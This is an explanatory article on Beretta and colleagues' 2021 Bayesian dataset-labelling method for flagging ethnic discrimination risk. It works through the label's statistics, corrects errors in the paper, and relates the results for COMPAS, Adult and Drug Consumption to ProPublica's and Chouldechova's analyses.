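# Beretta, Vetrò, Lepri and De Martin's 2021 method for flagging discrimination risk in datasets

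## The paper, its authors and earlier dataset labels

A dataset label is a short summary, in a standard format, of what a dataset contains, for people deciding whether to train a machine-learning model on it. *Detecting discriminatory risk through data annotation based on Bayesian inferences* (Beretta, Vetrò, Lepri and De Martin, 2021) proposed a label to warn that a model trained on the data may discriminate against ethnic minorities. The label consists of four sets of simple statistics, which can be calculated without training a model, from a table counting how many people of each ethnic group had each outcome. The paper appeared in March 2021 at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing.

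Antonio Vetrò and Juan Carlos De Martin worked at the Nexa Center for Internet & Society at the Politecnico di Torino, and Bruno Lepri worked at the Fondazione Bruno Kessler in Trento. Elena Beretta, then a doctoral student, belonged to both institutions. The paper is also chapter 4 of her dissertation, *Algorithms for Social Good* (2021), which De Martin and Lepri supervised with Vetrò as advisor. The chapter adds a discussion of the method's limits, mainly that it uses only the available data, and nobody knows how much the data differ from the real population.

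Beretta received her doctorate in May 2021, according to her Nexa Center page, and is now an assistant professor at VU Amsterdam, where she studies how people and AI systems interact. Her publications include papers from 2024 and 2025 on gender and social bias in computer vision. Vetrò, an associate professor at the Politecnico di Torino, has stayed closer to the subject of the 2021 paper. His research topics there include bias audits, automating data documentation, and synthetic data.

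### The terms

Suppose a bank wants a computer program to decide who gets a credit card. It has records of past customers' income, age, sex, ethnicity and address, and of which customers failed to pay. In supervised learning, a program uses records like these, where the answer is already known, to work out a rule, called the model, that it can apply to new applicants. The target variable is what the bank wants to predict, here default. Beretta and colleagues write it as Y, with 1 for the outcome they treat as unfavourable. Ethnicity and sex are protected attributes (written A), which are personal characteristics on which unequal treatment may be unlawful or unfair. The bank would normally draw perhaps 70 or 80 per cent of the records at random as the training set and keep the rest to test the model.

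Deleting the ethnicity column often fails to prevent discrimination, because an address may reveal ethnicity fairly well. The deletion then makes any discrimination harder to detect.

In most machine-learning work, "data annotation" means attaching a label to a single record, such as marking a photograph as showing a cat. Beretta and colleagues use the term for a summary label that describes a whole dataset. They do not keep the two senses entirely separate, since their related work includes a crowdsourcing system for labelling single records.

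### The problem as the authors put it

Beretta and colleagues list six weaknesses in the way developers handle data. Some are practical. Developers have many datasets for the same problem but no easy way to choose among them, and collecting data with every group in proportion takes time and money. Developers also pay more attention to the model's mathematics than to how the data came about, and they may neglect a technique's statistical assumptions, such as normally distributed errors in linear regression.

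The remaining two complaints matter more for what follows. The first is that most training data are "found", meaning that somebody took what already existed. In a properly random survey, each member of the population has a known chance of selection. That isn't guaranteed with found data, and some groups may have been far less likely than others to be included. The second is that developers who check their data at all often do so after they have trained and deployed the model, when correction is expensive and its decisions may already have harmed some people.

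The authors add to these a confusion they call "miss-dependency", which means mistaking association for cause. Their example is that people with small feet make more spelling mistakes than people with large feet, because children have small feet and are still learning to spell. A person who saw the figures would probably think of age. A model can use only the statistical properties of the columns, so if the data link an ethnic group with an outcome, it may use that link regardless of what produced it.

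The label deals well with the complaint about timing, since anyone who holds the dataset can calculate it before training starts. It at best partly addresses the complaint about found data, because it shows a group's share of the records but not the share that group ought to have. It does not separate cause from association. All four sets of statistics describe how often things occur, alone or together, so a dataset on feet and spelling would get the same label whether or not small feet caused spelling mistakes.

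The authors then pose two research questions. The first is whether one can establish the probable composition of the training set from the available dataset. For a simple random draw the answer is hardly in doubt, because a large random sample has roughly the same proportions as its source. The second is whether datasets commonly used by machine-learning researchers carry a risk of future discrimination because of their structure. This question is much harder because it concerns the behaviour of models that do not yet exist. The authors confine it to ethnicity, citing recent cases as their reason. In one, a commercial algorithm in US health care rated black patients as healthier than white patients who had the same risk of complications. In another, Google's image-labelling service labelled a thermometer a "gun" when a black person held it and an "electronic device" when a white person did.

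### Datasheets and nutrition labels

Two proposals of 2018 had already set out how to document a dataset for its users, and Beretta and colleagues cite both.

Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took their idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset consists of written answers to set questions. In the version of January 2020 these fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset:

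- motivation
- composition
- collection process
- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling
- uses
- distribution
- maintenance

Dataset creators read all the questions before collecting any data, then answer each group of questions when they reach the stage it covers. Under composition, for instance, they state whether the data identify subpopulations, such as age groups, and how the records are distributed among them. Under collection, they state the sampling strategy, how much any crowdworkers were paid, and whether the people concerned consented.

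Gebru and colleagues spent about a year on the questions and tried them with product teams at two large US technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in their own section, so the researchers moved them to the relevant stages. They also worded the questions to discourage simple yes-or-no answers.

"Datasheets for Datasets" opposes having software fill in the sheet, because its main purpose for dataset creators is to make them reflect, which might lead them to change how they collect the data. The paper does not present a datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, and it concedes that finding unwanted bias often requires demographic information the creators do not have. Missing demographic information is a bigger problem for Beretta and colleagues, because their label cannot be produced without a column for the protected attribute,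 while a datasheet can still record that the column is missing.

Holland, Hosny and colleagues (2018), in *The Dataset Nutrition Label*, instead based their label on the table of nutrients that a 1990 US law requires on certain foods. They argued for a label because developers find problems late, a complaint for which Beretta and colleagues cite them. In their anonymous survey, 47 per cent of respondents reported some form of data analysis before building a model, while 74 per cent said their organisations had no explicit best practices for it. Holland and colleagues acknowledged that the survey was small and that its respondents came disproportionately from the private sector in America and Europe.

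Their label consists of modules that its author can combine as the dataset requires. Three are descriptive: metadata (the only compulsory one), provenance, and an explanation of each variable. A statistics module gives simple figures for every column, and "pair plots" show how any two columns the reader chooses vary together. A probabilistic module uses BayesDB, a platform from MIT that infers a model of how the data arose and generates synthetic records from it, which helps where real records are few. This is a much fuller use of Bayesian analysis than in the 2021 paper, which uses Bayes' theorem only to convert one set of proportions into another.

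The seventh module, "ground truth correlations", compares the dataset with an outside source. Holland and colleagues tried it on Dollars for Docs, a ProPublica database of payments by drug and device companies to doctors and teaching hospitals between August 2013 and December 2015. They matched the payments to the 2010 US census by postal code and found a slight positive correlation between payments and white areas, and a slight negative one with rural areas. Readers of found data need an outside benchmark like this most, though Holland and colleagues warned that the benchmark may have faults of its own. Beretta and colleagues did not adopt this module. They say the Nutrition Label influenced their graphical design, and they present their results in much the same way, as a stack of titled boxes with a few figures in each.

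### The label of 2018

The same four authors had already proposed a dataset label of their own in *Ethical and Socially-Aware Data Labels* (Beretta, Vetrò and colleagues, 2019). They presented the paper in September 2018 at SIMBig, a conference on information management and big data in Lima, and the proceedings came out the following year. They addressed software engineers and described their three-part label as complementary to the two others.

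Disproportion is the uneven spread of records across groups. The authors note that unevenness is not always a fault. If an analyst wants to study people with high incomes, a sample of high earners represents the group being studied. But if poorer people were less likely to be sampled in a study of the whole population, the sample's average income will be too high and conclusions about that population will be wrong.

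Correlation and collinearity concern columns that carry the same information. Two columns are collinear when one is a linear transformation of the other, or nearly so. This part of the label dealt with proxies, such as an address that stands in for race. The authors supported it with a condition from the fairness literature, that a model's prediction should be independent of the protected attribute once the true outcome is known. But this condition applies to predictions, and none exist yet when a label is made before training.

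Beretta, Vetrò, Lepri and De Martin used two international standards for data quality. ISO/IEC 25012 defines 15 characteristics of good data, and ISO/IEC 25024 provides 63 metrics for them. The authors selected the five characteristics that do not depend on the hardware or software in use: accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and currentness.

Beretta, Vetrò, Lepri and De Martin tested the label on records of credit card customers in Taiwan from April to September 2005, with default as the target variable. The dataset has no column for race, so they used sex, age, education and marital status. Women made up 60 per cent of the customers, 46.7 per cent had attended university, and married and single people were about equally common. Age was the most skewed, with most customers between 25 and 40, and they advised caution in using it. This advice has little support because, as they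 admitted, they had no figures for the population the customers came from. People of that age may simply have held more cards.

Beretta and colleagues examined correlation with mosaic plots, in which each combination of group and outcome is a rectangle with an area proportional to its frequency. The colour shows how far the count departs from the one expected if group and outcome were unrelated. Suppose 20 per cent of all customers default, so that 1,000 graduates should produce about 200 defaults. If there are 240, the difference divided by the square root of the expected count (the Pearson residual) is 40/√200, or about 2.8, and the rectangle turns blue. A shortfall turns it red, and grey means the count is consistent with independence. The counts departed from independence at every level of education and for both sexes. For marital status, they did so only among customers who defaulted.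 Beretta and colleagues concluded that anyone using the data for automated decisions should take these associations into account. They did not report a measure of how strong the associations were, and with many thousands of customers even a weak one can be statistically significant.

The quality test contributed least. The authors could apply only five of the 63 metrics to the dataset, all measuring accuracy or completeness, and it scored perfectly on each. A dataset can score perfectly on these metrics even if its records reflect unfair treatment.

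They left three tasks for later: specifying measures of correlation for different types of variable, designing a graphic that engineers could understand quickly, and automating the label and releasing the code. Some work on the measures followed soon after. In a 2019 article, Vetrò, Beretta and others applied the variance inflation factor to a survey of students' drinking, a test Beretta also describes in her dissertation. The factor is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of one column's variation that the other columns account for. A value of 1 means no overlap, and anything above 10 is commonly considered serious. Age, health, absences from school and quality of family relationships scored between 1.01 and 1.03, so these columns had almost no overlap.

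### What changed by 2021

Beretta, Vetrò, Lepri and De Martin do not present their 2021 method as a revision of this label, and they do not cite the 2018 work. When they mention a "similar approach", an operational framework for identifying the risk of bias, they cite Beretta, Santangelo and colleagues (2019), *The invisible power of fairness. How machine learning shapes democracy*. That paper surveys mathematical definitions of fairness, such as equal rates of favourable decisions for every group, and relates them to different ideas of democracy. It contains no framework for labelling data. The description fits the 2018 label much better, so a mistaken reference seems the most likely explanation.

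The 2021 method still uses two measures from the earlier work. It measures disproportion as the share of each group and each outcome in the data, and it compares observed with expected counts to measure dependence between ethnicity and the target variable. The authors added an effect size, which the earlier test lacked, to express the strength of that dependence on a scale from small to large. They also designed the graphic they had promised.

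They also added the share of records that combine a given group with a given outcome, the share of each outcome within a group, and the share of each group within an outcome. They applied all of this to three datasets instead of one. They accepted fewer types of variable, allowing only categorical variables and only two possible outcomes.

They dropped the ISO quality metrics, which matters little for this purpose. Dropping collinearity is harder to defend. They still warn in the introduction to the 2021 paper that removing a protected attribute can make discrimination worse and harder to find, yet the new label compares ethnicity only with the outcome. If a bank responded to the label's warning by deleting the ethnicity column but kept the addresses, the label would not show what the addresses reveal about ethnicity.

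## How the four sets of statistics are calculated

Beretta and colleagues call the label's four sets of statistics "modules" and explain them with an invented population. The figures for this population contain a mistake that needs correcting first.

In their example, 60 per cent of the population is white, 35 per cent black and 15 per cent Asian. The chance of a good outcome (Y = 0) is 70 per cent for white people, 20 per cent for black people and 60 per cent for Asian people. The three groups add up to 110 per cent. One possible repair is to assume that "15" was a slip for "5", which leaves the other figures as they are. Cutting the white share to 50 per cent would also work, and nothing in the paper settles which figure is wrong. With 5 per cent Asian, a population of 1,000 looks like this:

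| | Good outcome (Y = 0) | Bad outcome (Y = 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 420 | 180 | 600 |
| Black | 70 | 280 | 350 |
| Asian | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 520 | 480 | 1,000 |

### Dependence

The first module measures how strongly ethnicity and outcome are associated. Beretta et al. consider this kind of dependence a major cause of discrimination, except in fields such as medicine, where a patient's sex may help detect a disease.

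Like the mosaic plots of 2018, the calculation starts from the counts to expect if ethnicity made no difference. The expected count E for any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of people n. For white people with good outcomes it is 600 × 520 / 1,000, or 312, and the observed count O is 420, which is 108 more. Black people have 70 good outcomes against an expected 182, and Asian people 30 against 26. Pearson's chi-squared squares each difference, divides it by the expected count, and adds up the results:

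χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The cell for white people with good outcomes contributes 108²/312, or about 37.4, and the six cells sum to 222.8. If outcome and ethnicity were independent, the total would be 0.

Chi-squared also grows with the size of the dataset. Ten times as many people in the same proportions would give 2,228. The authors therefore convert it into two measures that stay the same when only the number of people changes, the contingency coefficient C and the effect size w:

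C = √(χ² / (χ² + n))

w = √(χ² / n)

In the example, C is 0.43 and w is 0.47. Each can be calculated from the other, since w = √(C² / (1 − C²)), so reporting both adds no information. Beretta and colleagues include w because it has a conventional scale, on which 0.1 is small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large. They describe a w of 0.0999 in one of their datasets as "very small", so they evidently treat each of these values as the lower limit of its category. On that reading, the dependence in the example is medium, though close to large.

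The label gives the range of C as 0 to 1, but with only two outcomes C cannot exceed √½, or about 0.71. A C of 0.43 is therefore about 61% of the maximum, rather than the 43% the printed range implies.

Small groups hardly affect w, which is a worse problem for a method meant to protect minorities. Suppose a group makes up 1 per cent of a dataset and all its members have the bad outcome, while only half of everybody else does. Then w is just under 0.1, and the label would show a very small dependence. In small datasets, w tends to be too high. With 200 people in three groups, chance produces a w of about 0.09 on average, even if ethnicity makes no difference. Beretta and colleagues advise readers to interpret this module in relation to the amount of data, but they give no rule for doing so.

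The chi-squared formula in the paper also has two misprints. The authors write it in two forms that ought to be equal. The first divides by the observed count instead of the expected one. The second should be

χ² = n (Σ O² / (row total × column total) − 1)

but lacks the "minus 1". In the example, the first misprint raises chi-squared from 222.8 to 317.9 and w to 0.56, which would change the verdict from medium to large. The second gives 1,222.8, and it would give 1,000 for a population of this size even if ethnicity and outcome were independent.

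The authors' results cannot have come from either misprint. The first, which uses observed counts, would require dividing by zero, because their drug-use dataset has a group of three people with no non-users. The second could never produce a C below 0.71, and all of theirs are below 0.16. For COMPAS, their dataset of US criminal defendants, the correct formula gives the C they report, 0.1413. The mistakes seem to affect only the write-up, but they could mislead anyone who programs the method from the paper. *Development of a visual data annotation system based on Bayesian inference*, Lotfi's 2023 master's thesis, which Vetrò and De Martin supervised, repeats the first misprint.

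### Diverseness and inclusiveness

Diverseness is the share of each group and of each outcome in the data:

P(A = a) = people in group a / n

P(Y = y) = people with outcome y / n

In the repaired example, the authors' "prior probabilities" are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05 for the three groups, 0.52 for good outcomes and 0.48 for bad ones. The authors interpret these as predictions about the training set, assuming that the developer draws it at random, as a non-expert might, without stratifying (drawing separately from each group to keep the proportions fixed) or resampling.

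A share of 0.52 is the chance that a single record drawn at random has a good outcome, and also the share of good outcomes to expect in the training set. Beretta and colleagues interpret the module more loosely, suggesting that it measures how probable it is that the training set consists mainly of one outcome. The chance that good outcomes form a majority there is much higher than 0.52. If a developer draws 700 of the 1,000 people at random, it is about 97 per cent.

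Inclusiveness is the share of all records that combine a given group with a given outcome:

P(A = a and Y = y) = P(A = a) × P(Y = y | A = a)

The vertical bar means "given", so the last term is the share of group a that has outcome y. For black people with bad outcomes, the calculation is 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.28, the same as dividing the 280 people in that cell by 1,000. This module can reveal combinations that provide few examples for training a model. Asian people with bad outcomes make up only 2 per cent of the people in the repaired example. The figure is low because the Asian group is small, and only the other modules show that the bad outcome is fairly common within it.

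Everyone belongs to exactly one cell, so the shares in this module must add up to 1, which gives a quick way to check any label. The shares in the paper's own example fail this check because they add up to 1.10.

### Training likelihood

The fourth module contains two sets of shares that are easily confused. The first is the share of each outcome within a group, P(Y | A). For the bad outcome, this is the group's base rate, which in the example is 0.80 for black people and 0.30 for white people. The second is the share of each group within an outcome, P(A | Y). In the example, black people make up 0.58 of those with bad outcomes, compared with 0.35 of the population.

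Bayes' theorem turns one kind of share into the other:

P(A | Y) = P(Y | A) × P(A) / P(Y)

For black people with good outcomes this is 0.35 × 0.20 / 0.52, or 0.13. The paper's figures for good outcomes differ from the repaired ones as follows:

| Share of people with good outcomes | In the paper | With 5 per cent Asian |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Black | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Asian | 0.18 | 0.06 |
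| Total | 1.20 | 1.00 |

The authors apparently calculated the share of good outcomes by adding up the shares of people with bad outcomes (0.18, 0.28 and 0.06) and subtracting the total, 0.52, from 1. This gave them 0.48, but the shares of people with good outcomes in their example add up to 0.58. Dividing by 0.48 then made every group's share of the good outcomes too large. The paper also contains a general version of the theorem, in which P(Y = y) is a sum over all the groups. If the authors had applied it to both outcomes, they would have got a total of 1.10 for good and bad outcomes together.

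The figure for Asian people depends heavily on the choice of repair. If white people made up 50 per cent of the population and Asian people 15 per cent, Asian people would account for 18 per cent of the good outcomes instead of 6 per cent.

Later public versions keep the same example and chi-squared formula. These versions are the accepted manuscript of Beretta and colleagues' ACM paper, available in the Politecnico di Torino's repository since May 2021, and chapter 4 of Beretta's dissertation. The repository lists the publisher's final version of the paper as restricted, so that version may contain a correction.

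The name "training likelihood" is misleading, because no training takes place and "likelihood" in statistics normally means the probability of the observed data under a model. Lotfi's thesis describes the module in this usual sense, as a measure of how well a model's parameters fit the data, and discusses overfitting, where a model fits its training data too closely to work on new data. But the thesis calculates the statistic simply by dividing the share in a cell by the share of the target value.

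### In what sense the method is Bayesian

Anyone who has the table of counts can do without Bayes' theorem, because dividing 70 by 520 gives Black people's share of the good outcomes. The theorem is useful when someone knows the groups' sizes and rates but not the counts, as in the invented example. Even then it only rearranges proportions, and statisticians who reject Bayesian methods accept it too.

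The method does not perform Bayesian inference in the usual sense, which Lotfi defines as using new data to update the probability of a hypothesis. For example, an analyst might start with a belief about the proportion of a group that uses a drug and revise it as records come in. Beretta and colleagues call a prior probability a "degree of belief" and write that users, who cannot know whether the data represent the real world, have to draw up several hypotheses about it and give each a probability. But their method has no step for assigning or updating these probabilities. Its "priors" are shares of the dataset, and its "posteriors" are shares of particular rows or columns. The method also does not use a Bayesian network, a model that represents variables as points on a diagram and their dependencies as links between them.

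The label gives rates to three decimal places but doesn't show how uncertain they are. All three people in the small group in the drug dataset had used cannabis, so the label gives a rate of 1.000. Of the 3,175 black defendants in COMPAS, 1,661 had reoffended, so it gives 0.523. If an analyst treated each set of people as a random sample of a larger group, and initially considered every possible rate equally probable, there would be a 95 per cent probability that the larger group's rate was between 0.40 and 0.99 for cannabis use and between 0.51 and 0.54 for reoffending.

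In her dissertation, Beretta defends the method as a "worst-case inference prediction". If students under 20 in a dataset are more likely to finish their studies, this may be true of students in general or only of those records. The dataset alone cannot settle which, so her method assumes that the pattern holds only in the records, and that a model trained on them would learn a false pattern. Assuming the worst is reasonable for a warning label, but the warning is the same whether the worst case is probable or far-fetched.

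Beretta suggests addressing this in future with a margin of error. The calculation would be Bayesian in the ordinary sense, starting from a prior probability that the data match reality. Researchers might estimate that probability by generating a range of possible populations, but they would still need evidence from outside the dataset to choose a sensible prior.

### Predicting the training set

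On their first research question, Beretta et al. conclude that one can infer the probable make-up of the training set from the available dataset, provided the developer draws the training set at random. They report no trial comparing their predictions with randomly drawn training sets, but for large groups sampling theory makes such a trial unnecessary.

COMPAS has 6,172 records, of which 51.4 per cent belong to black defendants. A 70 per cent training set contains about 4,320 of them. When someone draws n records from a dataset of N without putting any back, the standard deviation of a group's share is

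√( p(1 − p)/n × (N − n)/(N − 1) )

where p is the group's share of the whole dataset. The second fraction makes the result smaller, because a sample that includes most of the records cannot differ much from the full set. Here the standard deviation is about 0.42 percentage points. In 95 draws out of 100, black defendants' share of the training set will therefore be within about 0.8 points of 51.4 per cent. The same would be true of any characteristic with a similar share, such as an odd-numbered birthday, so the result is a consequence of random sampling and supplies no evidence about discrimination.

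A very small group can be missing entirely from the training set or the test set. Each member of the three-person group in the drug dataset has a 30 per cent chance of being left out of the training set, so all three are left out about 3 per cent of the time (0.3³ = 0.027). The more common problem is that all three end up in the training set, which happens in about 34 per cent of draws and leaves nobody from the group to test the model on.

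Rates within small groups can shift as well. COMPAS has 11 Native American defendants, five of whom had reoffended, so the label gives a rate of 0.455. If eight of the 11 go into the training set, the rate there could range from 0.25 to 0.625, depending on which three are left out. The label is least reliable as a forecast for such small groups, for which a warning about minorities might be most useful.

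Stratified sampling would remove most of this variation. A developer who has already drawn the training set doesn't need a prediction either, since counting its records gives the exact shares. The prediction is mainly useful to people who publish a dataset or are still choosing one.

### Declared limits and planned extensions

Beretta and colleagues restrict their method to classification (assigning people to categories), categorical variables, two outcomes and one protected attribute at a time. Their use of Bayes' theorem also requires that nobody belong to two ethnic groups at once, so people of mixed ethnicity need their own categories. The drug dataset has such categories, including the three-person group.

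The authors planned three extensions. The first was to cover several protected attributes together by treating each combination, such as black women, as a group. The formulas would work unchanged, but the groups would shrink quickly. Seven ethnic groups, two sexes and five age bands make 70 combinations, or 140 cells once each is split by outcome. The 1,885 people in the drug dataset would average about 13 per cell, and since 91 per cent are white, many cells would be empty or nearly empty.

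The second was to go beyond two outcomes, for instance to regression, where a model predicts a number. Three or four categories would be fairly easy to handle, because chi-squared and the various shares work for a table of any size. An income in dollars would require either replacing the measures or dividing people into bands, in which case the results would depend on the cutoffs the analyst chose.

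The third, an extension to data without a target variable, would be the hardest. Dependence, inclusiveness and training likelihood all require a known outcome for each person, so the label would contain only half of the diverseness module, the share of each group in the data.

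## What the method showed on three datasets

Beretta and colleagues applied the label to three public datasets that machine-learning researchers often use, with ethnicity as the protected attribute in each.

The COMPAS dataset is named after a score, sold by the company Northpointe, that US courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica assembled the data to check whether the score was biased. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the sheriff's office of Broward County, Florida, supplied the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and looked up their later arrests in public records. Beretta and colleagues use 6,172 of these people, a subset ProPublica had prepared for part of its own analysis. In this dataset, "reoffending" means a new arrest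 within two years.

The Drug Consumption dataset records the personality traits, social and economic circumstances, and use of 18 drugs of 1,885 people. The authors chose cannabis use as the target variable but do not say how recently or how often someone must have used it to count as a user.

The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from the US Census Bureau's 1994 database, according to *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023). The target variable is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the authors treat earning $50,000 or less as the unfavourable outcome.

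The table gives their main results. They did not report chi-squared, but it follows from w and the number of people.

| | COMPAS | Drug Consumption | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6,172 | 1,885 | 48,842 |
| Unfavourable outcome (Y = 1) | New arrest | Cannabis use | $50,000 or less |
| Share with this outcome | 0.455 | 0.671 | 0.761 |
| Effect size w | 0.143 (small) | 0.158 (small) | 0.100 (very small) |
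| Chi-squared | 126 | 47 | 487 |
| White share of the data | 0.341 | 0.912 | 0.855 |
| Black share of the data | 0.514 | 0.018 | 0.096 |
| **Base rate of Y = 1** | | | |
| White | 0.391 | 0.677 | 0.746 |
| Black | 0.523 | 0.303 | 0.879 |
| Asian (in Adult, with Pacific Islander) | 0.258 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Hispanic | 0.371 | – | – |
| Native American | 0.455 | – | 0.883 |
| White/Black | – | 0.700 | – |
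| White/Asian | – | 0.800 | – |
| Black/Asian | – | 1.000 | – |
| Other | 0.362 | 0.794 | 0.877 |

### Dependence and group shares

Beretta and colleagues find no worrying dependence between ethnicity and outcome in any of the datasets. But they regard COMPAS as proven to contain bias, so they conclude that this module alone is not enough to reveal a risk.

For COMPAS, the chi-squared statistic for ethnicity and new arrests is about 126 on 5 degrees of freedom. If the two were unrelated, it would exceed 11.1 only one time in 20, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The dependence still counts as small because the thresholds for w are high. When two groups are the same size and about half of all people have the outcome, w is roughly the gap between the groups' rates, so a "medium" w would need a gap of about 30 percentage points. The gap between black and white defendants in COMPAS is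 13 percentage points.

In Adult, 12 per cent of black people earned more than $50,000, compared with 25 per cent of white people. This gap is also 13 points, yet w is lower than in COMPAS, and the authors call it very small. It is lower mainly because black people make up only 10 per cent of Adult but 51 per cent of COMPAS. A developer who used w to choose between the two datasets would therefore pick Adult as the safer one.

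The authors also describe the large white majorities in Adult and Drug Consumption as distortions, but give no population figures for comparison.

Beretta and colleagues' second research question was whether popular datasets carry a risk of future discrimination, and they found that all three show distortions to some degree. They set no threshold for a warning and did not test a dataset they expected to pass, so the three warnings provide little evidence of how often the label would raise a false alarm.

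### An error of scale

The entries in the inclusiveness module are shares of all records, so they should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.6172 for COMPAS, 0.1885 for Drug Consumption and 0.4886 for Adult. Apart from rounding, these sums equal the number of people in each dataset divided by 10,000 for the first two and by 100,000 for Adult. The authors evidently divided the counts by these round numbers instead of by the number of people.

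| | Published | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Black defendants with a new arrest (COMPAS) | 0.166 | 0.269 |
| White cannabis users (Drug Consumption) | 0.117 | 0.618 |
| White people earning $50,000 or less (Adult) | 0.312 | 0.638 |

Within each dataset the combinations are still in the correct order, because every count has the same wrong divisor, but comparisons between datasets are incorrect. In the published figures, black defendants with a new arrest appear to be a larger share of COMPAS than white cannabis users are of Drug Consumption, when their true share is less than half that of the cannabis users. The two white groups in the table also appear to have very different shares, although their true shares are almost equal.

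The error may also have affected how the authors interpreted their results. They write that the probability of two properties occurring together is related to the sample size. This is true of counts divided by a fixed number, but a share would not be expected to grow with the dataset. They may have meant the size of each group, since their evidence is that the highest figures in Drug Consumption and Adult are for white people.

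The wrong figures appear in the January 2021 preprint, including in the finished label for COMPAS, and Beretta repeats the table unchanged in her dissertation. The publisher's restricted version may have corrected them. The other modules do not have this fault, and their figures can be used to check the correction. Multiplying black defendants' share of COMPAS (0.514) by their base rate (0.523) gives 0.269.

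### Base rates and ProPublica's finding

Beretta and colleagues make their strongest claim about COMPAS. They write that the differences in probability "anticipate" ProPublica's finding that the score overestimated reoffending by black defendants and underestimated it for white defendants. They cite the base rates, 0.523 for black defendants and 0.391 for white defendants, and each group's share of the people with a new arrest, 0.591 and 0.293. The black share is about twice the white share, but much of that gap comes from the dataset having about 1.5 times as many black defendants as white.

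ProPublica found that COMPAS's error rates differed between black and white defendants. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted anything above 4 as a prediction of reoffending. It then compared the predictions with later arrests for 7,214 people, a slightly larger set than the 6,172. Among those with no new arrest, 44.9 per cent of black defendants and 23.5 per cent of white defendants had scored above 4 (the false positive rates). Among those with a new arrest, 28.0 per cent of black defendants and 47.7 per cent of white defendants had scored 4 or below (the false negative rates).

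The method does not use the scores, so it cannot detect mistakes of either kind. If a court classified defendants as high-risk by tossing a coin, the label would be the same, with base rates of 0.523 and 0.391, but the false positive rate would be 50 per cent for both groups.

Base rates do constrain the mistakes a score can make, however. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an identity that links them:

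FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are a group's false positive and false negative rates, and p is its base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value or precision, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who reoffend. The identity follows from counting the people in a group of N. Of these, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of them. For each person it correctly flags, it wrongly flags (1 − PPV)/PPV others. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the FPR.

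If precision and the false negative rate are the same for two groups, their false positive rates must be proportional to p/(1 − p), where p is each group's base rate. On the COMPAS label, p/(1 − p) is 1.10 for black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants, a ratio of about 1.7. With a precision of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.35 for both groups, the false positive rates would be about 48 and 28 per cent. The only exception is a score that never flags anyone wrongly, because both false positive rates would then be zero.

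The real score did not have equal precision or equal false negative rates, so base rates account for only part of what ProPublica found. In its data the false positive rate was 1.91 times as high for black defendants. The identity splits this into three factors:

- The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63.
- Precision was slightly higher for black defendants (63 per cent against 59), which lowers the ratio by a factor of 0.85.
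- The score caught 72 per cent of black reoffenders but only 52 per cent of white ones, a factor of 1.38.

Nothing in the label could have shown how the score would divide its mistakes in this way.

A developer also has some choice about where the imbalance falls. Chouldechova points out that a score can have equal false positive rates if either precision or false negative rates are allowed to differ. If precision were kept equal, lowering the false positive rate for black defendants to the white rate would mean missing about 70 per cent of black reoffenders. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) averaged the predictions of many models trained on COMPAS and obtained false positive rates that differed between groups by only 1.8 to 3 per cent. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found, on four datasets including COMPAS and Adult, that existing corrections mostly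 move unfairness from one measure to another, while better accuracy reduces the total.

So the base rates justify a warning, though a weaker one than the authors give. An imperfect model trained on COMPAS cannot be equal on all three measures, so someone will have to decide which inequality is acceptable, and that decision matters to defendants. Chouldechova shows that if a high-risk classification brings a longer sentence, the average sentences of people in each group who would not reoffend differ by the extra time multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and an extra year, that difference would be about two and a half months.

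### What lies behind a base rate

A base rate in COMPAS is a rate of arrest. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so many people with no new arrest may have reoffended. This matters most if police catch offenders from one group more often. Suppose black and white defendants both reoffended at a rate of 60 per cent, and police arrested 87 per cent of the black reoffenders but 65 per cent of the white ones. The recorded base rates would be about 0.52 and 0.39, the same as those on the label.

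In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues point out a separate problem with how people entered the dataset. Researchers can observe a new arrest only for someone who is free to be arrested. If judges detain black and white defendants at different rates, those released may differ from those detained in ways the records do not show. The sheriff's office also recorded Hispanic as a race, so nobody could be listed as both Hispanic and black.

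Base rates do not establish causes either. Beretta and colleagues write that in COMPAS success or failure is "determined by the membership to a specific ethnic group", which goes well beyond what they measured. They warn against this mistake themselves with their example of small feet and spelling. Age, earlier arrests and the type of charge could all contribute to the gap, and the label leaves them out. Chouldechova found that adjusting for such factors narrowed the gap in the risk scores. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a high-risk score were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.72 times as high after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and type of charge.

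### COMPAS and Adult as test data

The COMPAS base rates are probably also too high because of how ProPublica built its file. It collected arrests up to 1 April 2016, so only people the county had assessed by 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of records. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica had dropped people assessed after that date who had no new arrest, but kept 998 who had one. Without those 998, the base rate falls from 51 to 43 per cent for black defendants and from 39 to 30 per cent for white defendants. The false positive rates stay the same because they depend only on people with no new arrest.

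Barenstein worked with the file of 7,214 defendants from which the 6,172 come. His correction is far larger than the sampling uncertainty, which put the rate for black defendants in COMPAS between 0.51 and 0.54, but it hardly changes the gap between the groups. A developer who compared only the two base rates would reach much the same conclusion, while one who used either rate to estimate reoffending would be badly wrong.

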